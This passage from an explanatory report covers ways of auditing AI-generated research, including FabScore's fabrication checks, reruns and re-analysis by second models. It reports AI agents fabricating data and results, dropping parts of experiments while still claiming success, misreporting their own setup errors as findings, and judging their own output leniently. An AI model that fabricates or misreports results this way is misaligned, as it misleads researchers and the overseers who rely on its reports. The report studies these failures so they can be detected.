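3. For the remaining claims, the agent runs the relevant code. If an intermediate file is missing, it first tries to recreate the file with the paper's own scripts.
4. Each claim receives one of six verdicts.

The examples marked with an asterisk are invented:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
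|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | The paper reports 70.0%, the results file contains 0.700, and the code follows the described method* |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | A paper reports gains on real datasets, but the script contains typed-in scores and a comment about synthetic data |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | The success rate of 85.5% |
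| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number doesn't | A paper reports a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file has 2.2 |
| No code files | Neither code nor output exists for the claim | A table includes a method that appears nowhere in the files* |
| Insufficient evidence | Some evidence exists, but too little to decide | A file contains the reported score, but the script that produced it is missing* |

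If a claim has several faults, FabScore uses the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result. The typed-in scores would also count as experiment fabrication, but the wrong data come first in that order.

A "verified" claim may not have passed a rerun, because the agent can rely on existing results if they clearly belong to the claim. Most of the 206 claims with fabricated results were also caught without a rerun, since 86% contradicted saved files and only 10% contradicted a new run.

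### What it found in 144 papers

Chen and colleagues examined 144 papers with available code. They took 30 from each of three automated research systems (The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS), all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers that had code, and 27 of the rejected ones. FabScore verified 50.0% of the 6,978 claims in these papers, labeled 21.2% as fabrications and could not settle the other 28.8%.

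| Source | Claims | Fabricated | Unverifiable | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix of papers. The 27 rejected submissions account for about half of all the fabricated claims. One fault, such as a wrong formula for a metric, can also turn every number in a table into a fabrication.

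Of the 54 conference papers, 38 (70.4%) had at least one fabrication. That figure gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. If the fabrication rates for accepted and rejected papers stayed the same, the overall rate would be 77% at a conference that accepted 20% of its submissions.

FabScore found a much smaller share of fabricated claims in accepted papers than in rejected ones, but this comparison can make accepted papers seem too reliable because FabScore could not settle two thirds of their claims. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. At least one fabrication appeared in 16 of 27 accepted papers and 22 of 27 rejected papers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

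The conference also used AI reviewers, which criticized only 142 of the 1,027 claims that FabScore labeled as fabrications in these papers. They raised concerns about 52% of the data fabrications but only 10% of the experiment fabrications. Most of the reviews that raised these concerns pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and very few compared the paper with its code.

### How often the verdicts are right

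Six AI researchers checked FabScore's results on 30 of the papers. FabScore, using Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its agent, had flagged 144 claims as fabricated. Two researchers examined each flagged claim and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144, a precision of 98.6%, but they saw FabScore's verdict and explanation while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree. In 23 of the 142 confirmed cases, they disagreed with the type of fabrication FabScore had assigned, usually because it had detected a wrong number but not the faulty procedure behind it.

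Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications FabScore misses. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because someone would have had to find every fabrication in each paper by hand. But they also ran FabScore with OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex flagged 337 claims, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. Even if those 270 include everything Claude Code found, Claude Code missed the other 128, or almost half. This estimate is rough because each agent makes its own list of claims. Codex's precision was lower, at 80.1%, mostly because it called claims fabricated when the evidence was insufficient.

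Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered false accusations the greater problem. The 21.2% rate may therefore be too low by FabScore's definition.

### What counts as a fabrication

That definition covers any conflict between the paper and its code or results, whatever the cause. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "fabrication" more narrowly and treat misattribution as a separate fault. FabScore's instructions explicitly include numbers from the wrong run under result fabrication. But if FabScore finds neither code nor output for a claim, it labels the claim unverifiable.

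The two definitions can therefore classify the same results in nearly opposite ways. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 211 results, of which 47 had a wrong source and 6 had no source in the files. FabScore's rules would count the 47 as fabrications but mostly not the 6, for a rate of about 22%. Under the narrower definition, only the 6 could be fabrications, so the rate would be at most 3%.

For FabScore, Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. In about 524 claims, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of an experiment, and in another 64, made-up data replaced real data. These claims come closest to invention in the ordinary sense. They make up 8.4% of all claims, compared with 21.2% for all fabrications. Most of the other fabrications involved wrong formulas, steps that differed from the description, or numbers that contradicted the logs.

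FARS shows how far such rates can vary for a single system. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, recruited volunteer experts to review 140 of its papers with access to the code and logs. The next table combines their findings with FabScore's results on 30 FARS papers:

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claims that FabScore labeled as fabrications | 0.4% |
| Reviews that mention fabricated results | 7.4% |
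| Papers in which FabScore found a fabrication | 10.0% |
| Reviews that record an integrity violation | 16.7% |
| Papers with at least one such review | 27.9% |
| Reviews that describe any integrity problem, however minor | 44.0% |

The human reviewers also looked for invented citations, unfair comparisons and contradictions in the text, most of which FabScore doesn't check for. Chance may also explain part of the gap between 10.0% and 27.9%, since 3 papers out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. FARS compares its numbers with the saved results before it finishes a paper, which removes many of the errors FabScore is designed to find but doesn't fix a badly designed experiment.

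### Right numbers from the wrong method

A September 2026 study separates two questions that FabScore combines in one verdict: whether the code gives the reported numbers, and whether it follows the described method. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, started with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI methods. They had to exclude 92, including 79 with missing datasets or trained models. They then checked the remaining 96 by hand, with help from AI agents:

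| | Reported numbers reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch between code and description | 25 | 43 |
| At least one mismatch | 8 | 20 |

Eight of the 33 repositories that gave the right numbers (24%) had code that didn't match the report, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so a successful rerun was weak evidence that the code followed the described method. One report attributed a lower error to a technique that the code didn't use. The most common mismatches were substantially different algorithms (ten repositories) and test data or answers leaking into training or tuning (seven). Only one repository had hard-coded results, which were much rarer than in FabScore's sample, perhaps because AutoSOTA starts from working code.

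Shen and colleagues also built ReAgent, a system that reads the code and then runs it. The reading stage caught seven of the eight mismatches that a rerun alone would have missed. But ReAgent's published scores imply that this stage flagged 39 repositories and was right about only 23, so a person would still have to check each flag.

### Experiments that agents changed to get them running

An agent short of time or computing power may simplify an experiment until it runs. In August 2026, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, reported on 30 attempts by an agent to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. They give a successful execution rate of 93%, but only 13 of the 30 attempts passed every check. The other 17 had one or more of these problems:

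| Problem | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the experiment never ran | 16 | The agent skipped the older method that the new one was supposed to beat |
| The agent changed the data or training | 6 | It trained a summarization model from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained version |
| A central component was missing or replaced | 5 | A text lookup took the place of a failed text generator |
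| The smaller scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | Without large-scale pretraining, a newer type of image model lost to older ones |
| A result had an unexpected name in the file | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

Incomplete runs and naming problems account for 5 of the 17 attempts. In the other 12, the agent changed the method or training, or reached a conclusion that the reduced experiment could not support. In one, all nine runs on a set of simulated robot-control tasks crashed, but the report still claimed success on such tasks, based on a much simpler task.

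The evidence for the lookup is less clear. According to the paper's main table, the agent replaced a generator that failed to compile with a search for exact text matches. According to the appendix, the generator in the same attempt ran but answered from memory when its document search failed, getting 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. These accounts conflict, so this case is poor evidence that agents make such replacements.

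Some reductions were part of the assignment, although Yu and colleagues describe the changes to data and training as silent. In their sample instructions, they ask for a smaller experiment that fits on a laptop's graphics card. The program that sorts the problems also searches for phrases such as "from scratch", which would appear in an honest disclosure too. A reader would need the agents' reports to know how many of the six changes the agents concealed.

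### What a rerun cannot settle

Missing material can make a correct result impossible to reproduce. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, a report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but a rerun produced only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, probably because a download had failed, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. ReAgent therefore classified the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched". *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) proposes that the checking agent ask the authors for missing code, and that both authors and reviewers be able to see every later change.

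Even with all the files, a rerun may give a different number by chance. In the invented evaluation of 30 questions, ten runs gave an average of 50%, with a standard error of 1.7 points for those questions. Ten new runs would have the same uncertainty, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √2 × 1.7, or 2.4 points. A second average between about 45% and 55% wouldn't indicate an error. But a checker who accepts that range will also accept a reported 52% that someone copied from the wrong row. FabScore instructs its agent to flag numbers that don't match but doesn't specify how large a difference to allow. A checker can avoid this problem by using saved results from the original runs, which should match the paper exactly, apart from rounding.

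Money and computing time limit how much anyone can rerun. The 166 papers that FARS produced cost about $1,120 each, including computing and model use. Chen and colleagues had a single graphics processor, and they list long experiments as one reason why many claims remained unverifiable. A simplified experiment may not answer the original question. Shen and colleagues gave Codex and ReAgent the same task. Codex simplified one experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the reported improvement could not be verified. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got exactly the reported score, 99.42.

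A rerun also repeats any mistake in the analysis, such as the dropped timeouts that turned 70.0% into 72.9%. If the paper's stated method counts timeouts as failures, FabScore should detect that the code treats them differently and label the result an experiment fabrication. If the paper reports only that the model "succeeded in 72.9% of attempts", the agent may find no conflict and verify the number. A vague description can therefore lower a paper's fabrication rate without making its results more accurate.

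## Having a second model repeat the analysis

Rerunning a script repeats its mistakes. A second model can instead write a new script for the same data, as Straus did by hand for the voting study. When people did this on a large scale, in a project called Multi100, 507 analysts took several years to re-analyze 100 published studies. In June 2026, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues) tested whether a language model could do the same job.

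### Re-analyzing 180 published studies

The 180 studies came from psychology, economics and political science. For each one, the model received the data, the full paper and a claim in plain language, such as "people who sleep less earn less" (an invented example), but not the original analysis code. It had to choose the variables, the cases to include and the statistical method, then write and run its own code. It submitted a test statistic, the sample size and a verdict on whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The instructions prohibited copying statistics from the paper. Claude Opus 4.7, the main model, analyzed each study five times, starting from scratch each time, for at most $5 per attempt.

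To compare results across studies, the researchers converted each test statistic to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a t-statistic with df degrees of freedom, the usual conversion is

d = 2t / √df

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group averages 3 points more than another, d is 0.3. The researchers averaged d over the five attempts and counted the published effect as recovered if the average was within 0.05 of it, or half a point on this test. They also reported results for a looser limit of 0.20. They took the verdict from the majority of the five attempts.

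| | Claude, all studies | Claude, studies that people also re-analyzed | People, same studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies compared | 169 | 82 | 82 |
| Effect within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion as the paper | 80% | 95% | 83% |

Another 11 studies are missing from the first column because none of the five attempts produced a usable effect size. Counting them as failures lowers the 24% to 22%.

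The overall rate understates how well Claude re-analyzed original data. The percentages imply that it recovered 33 effects in the 82 studies that people had also re-analyzed, but only 7 in the other 87 (8%). Many of those 87 lacked their original data, so Claude instead analyzed data that another team had collected later to test the same finding. Even a perfect analysis of new data would rarely give the original number.

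Agreement about the conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems from the 80% and 95% rates. Every claim was a finding of its paper, so reaching the "same conclusion" always meant finding that the data supported the claim. A model that answered "support" without opening the data would have scored 100%. The study included no claims known to be false, so we can't tell from it how often Claude would reject one. When the researchers asked for a skeptical test, the rate fell only from 80% to 77%.

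Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the comparison with human analysts doesn't show that Claude was more accurate. The analysts could use any approach they could defend, while Claude may have stayed closer to the paper. Claude's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human averages.

Claude recovered 24% of effects with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the available data largely determine which analysis the model runs. If the described method has little influence on that choice, a mismatch between the model's result and a reported number may be weak evidence that the method doesn't produce the number.

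A mismatch is therefore a reason to look closer. A journal that applied the strict limit to the 82 studies would have flagged 60% of them using Claude's re-analyses and 72% using the human ones. Two other models recovered somewhat more effects across all studies (34% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for GLM-5.1), but a journal using them would still have flagged most studies.

### Repeating an analysis from its description

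*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model only to check whether an analysis can be reproduced from a written description of its steps. One model, the analyst, solves a task and writes both the code and a workflow, which lists the steps of the analysis in words. Another model, the inspector, receives the workflow and the location of the data but not the code, and writes new code from the workflow. If both programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible.

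In the invented evaluation with 1,000 records, suppose the workflow is only "average the scores", but the analyst's code drops the 40 timeouts and gets 72.9%. An inspector that counts timeouts as failures will get 70.0%, and the difference reveals the missing step. If the workflow is instead "delete the timeouts, then average the scores", the inspector will also get 72.9%, so the analysis will pass the check even though the researcher had decided to count timeouts as failures.

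Zeng and colleagues tested five models as analysts on 1,032 tasks with known answers, using GPT-4o as the main inspector. Under ordinary instructions, 64.4% of reproducible analyses gave the right answer, compared with 53.5% of analyses that ran but weren't reproducible. More than a third of the reproducible analyses were wrong. Part of the gap may exist because easy tasks are simpler both to describe and to get right.

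Reproducible analyses can still be wrong, and this is clearest on DiscoveryBench, a set of tasks from real scientific problems. The share of analyses by OpenAI's o3-mini that were reproducible rose from 55% to 72% when the model could revise its work after a failed inspection. Two experienced human analysts reached 67%, and they also got 67% of the answers right, while no model got more than 36% right. At least half of o3-mini's reproducible analyses must therefore have given a wrong answer.

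Failed attempts to repeat an analysis are useful because they expose differences between the code and the workflow that describes it. About half of the faulty workflows left out a step, a third described a step differently from the code, and the rest included steps that the code never carried out. But an analysis can be correct even if its workflow is faulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on one benchmark, at 81%, though its workflows were the hardest to repeat.

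### When the same task gives different answers

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, February 2026) measured how much analyses vary when the task stays the same. Six models made a total of 480 attempts to analyze 3,718 appointments to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each attempt had to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each organization and year, and estimate whether that rate rises or falls with the number of appointments. The models received the task as either one prompt or five, and repeated it ten times under each combination of settings.

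The estimated slopes fell into clusters, some positive and some negative, and attempts with identical settings could produce slopes in different clusters. Most results were compatible with no relationship, and the sign means little when a slope is so close to zero. But a few of the scripts written from a single prompt produced t-statistics large enough to suggest a significant relationship. A researcher who ran the analysis only once could have received one of these and reported a finding that most other attempts would not support.

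The scripts differed mainly in how they prepared the data. If the same person was appointed to the same position in 2014 and again in 2018, a script that sorts the records in the wrong order will mark the 2014 appointment as the reappointment and change the rates for both years. About 1.5% of the records (56) have no organization, and a script that keeps them as a separate group can add up to 12 rows, one per year, to a regression with about 200.

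The experiment covers one dataset and one task, and the models could not run their code and correct it. Agents that inspect their intermediate results might agree more often. They would still have to decide how to handle the 56 incomplete records, which the prompt didn't cover.

### Using disagreement to find open choices

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the distribution of results. To learn what causes the differences, a researcher can have each script save its row counts and choices along with its result. Suppose ten scripts analyze the invented evaluation after receiving only the instruction to report the success rate:

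| Scripts | Records read | Records averaged | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 960 | Every record equally | 72.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Every record equally | 70.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Short and long items equally | 60.0% |

With one row per script, pandas can produce this table directly:

```python
choices = ["records_read", "records_averaged", "weighting"]
scripts.groupby(choices, dropna=False)["result"].agg(["size", "min", "max"])
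```

A majority vote would select 72.9%, which is wrong if timeouts count as failures. A vote shows only which choice the models make most often. The researcher should instead find the first column from the left in the table where the scripts differ. All ten scripts read 1,000 records, but six left out the 40 timeouts and averaged only 960, so the instructions need a rule for timeouts. The researcher should choose that rule with the results hidden, so that a preferred answer can't influence the choice.

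After adding the rule to the instructions, the researcher repeats all ten analyses from the start. If nine scripts now report 70.0% and one reports 60.0%, the researcher next decides on the weighting. If the instructions settle every choice and two results still differ, at least one script probably has a bug. If the minimum and maximum differ within a single row of the table, the scripts differ in an unrecorded choice.

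### Why agreement can mislead

This method reveals a choice only if the models' scripts handle it differently. If all ten scripts had skipped the timeouts, the table would have had one row and the researcher would have seen no sign of a problem.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine what happens when people treat such agreement as independent evidence in safety assessments, which combine many pieces of research to estimate whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers that each suggest the system is safe look convincing if their errors are independent, but they can all be wrong together if they rely on the same wrong assumption about how AI systems behave. The researchers expect AI-generated research to have more errors in common than human research does, because copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers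 learned in training) and different models often share training data and methods.

Suppose a model wrongly drops timeouts in 20% of its analyses. If the errors were independent, five repeated analyses would all make this mistake in one case in 3,125 (0.2⁵). But if half of the errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that misleads every analysis on 10% of tasks, all five will make the mistake in about one case in ten. Running 50 analyses instead of five would not reduce that rate.

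Bowkis and colleagues give an argument but do not measure the correlation. Holtdirk and colleagues' data contain a small example of it. In nine attempts, the model ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired measurements, and submitted the sum of the ranks as if it were a z-score. All nine had a value of 15 and a sample size of 5, so they probably concerned the same study. A z-score of 15 would be overwhelming evidence, while a rank sum of 15 from five pairs has a two-sided p-value of 0.06. Each attempt started in a fresh environment, so it could not have copied the others.

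Analyses can also make the same mistake because they share instructions or data, as Claude's and Straus's did with the 2020 study's definition of universal vote-by-mail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. A second model that analyzed only the log would also get 22%, and would have to examine the token limit to find the cause.

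### What different models and fixed rules can catch

A second model can catch errors in an analysis even if it shares some of the first model's mistakes, but it will catch fewer. In Schwartz's physics calculation, models from three companies caught one another's errors, although they all missed some of the same terms. The benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap, and similar success rates don't show whether they fail on the same cases. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, for example, each recovered about a third of the published effects, but they may have failed on different studies.

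Another reply is to judge results with a benchmark instead of relying on a model or a person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give this reply to Bowkis and colleagues in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception, and argue that flawed human judgment could not let errors pass because an objective benchmark measured whether each method worked. The reply holds only as far as the benchmark measures the right thing and the code computes its score correctly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against.

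A fixed rule for checking a data analysis can be very simple. Holtdirk and colleagues reviewed every effect larger than 10 standard deviations, which is almost never plausible, and found the nine rank sums and 11 other faulty results among 6,300 attempts. In nine of those 11, the conversion had used the wrong degrees of freedom. If t is 6 and df is 400, d should be 0.6, but using 1 for df gives 12. With a t of 2, the same error gives 4 instead of 0.2, which is still absurd but too small for the rule to catch. A rule that compares the degrees of freedom with the sample size could catch both errors.

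The expected value in such a rule should come from the plan or the data, not from the script being tested. Claude Fable 5's completion check was flawed because its expected value came from the script. A fixed program and a model can also work better together than either does alone, as they did for tracing numbers in the AI-written papers.

Asking a model which of two analyses is better is a less reliable way to get a second opinion, especially if the model wrote one of them. Models can favor their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could increase it.

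The bias varies between models. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged its own workflows to be reproducible more often than other inspectors did, while GPT-4o and o3-mini showed no such tendency. A researcher can largely avoid this bias by having the second model recompute the number and using a program to compare the two values.

### How practitioners check the output

People who use language models for charts and data often rely on quicker checks. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people who make data visualizations professionally. The interviews took place in September and October 2025 and covered eight countries. One person described the most common problem as code that runs but gives slightly wrong results, for instance by grouping the data incorrectly. The participants mentioned these ways of checking a model's output, and some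 used several:

| Check | People, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | 8 |
| Check a few values | 5 |
| Check descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Run the code | 4 |
| Compare with the raw data | 3 |
| Ask the same or another model to check or run tests | 3 |
| Read the code | 2 |
| Consult trusted outside sources | 2 |
| Ask for several types of chart for the same task | 2 |

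Spivak and colleagues warn against treating these counts as estimates for the whole profession. The sample was small, and someone who didn't mention a check may still use it.

The checks also differ in what they can find. One participant compares the minimum, maximum and median with the source data. In the invented evaluation, this would not reveal that the script drops the 40 timeouts, because every score is 0 or 1 and the three values are 0, 1 and 1 with or without them. The three people who compare the output with the raw data could find the error by counting the records.
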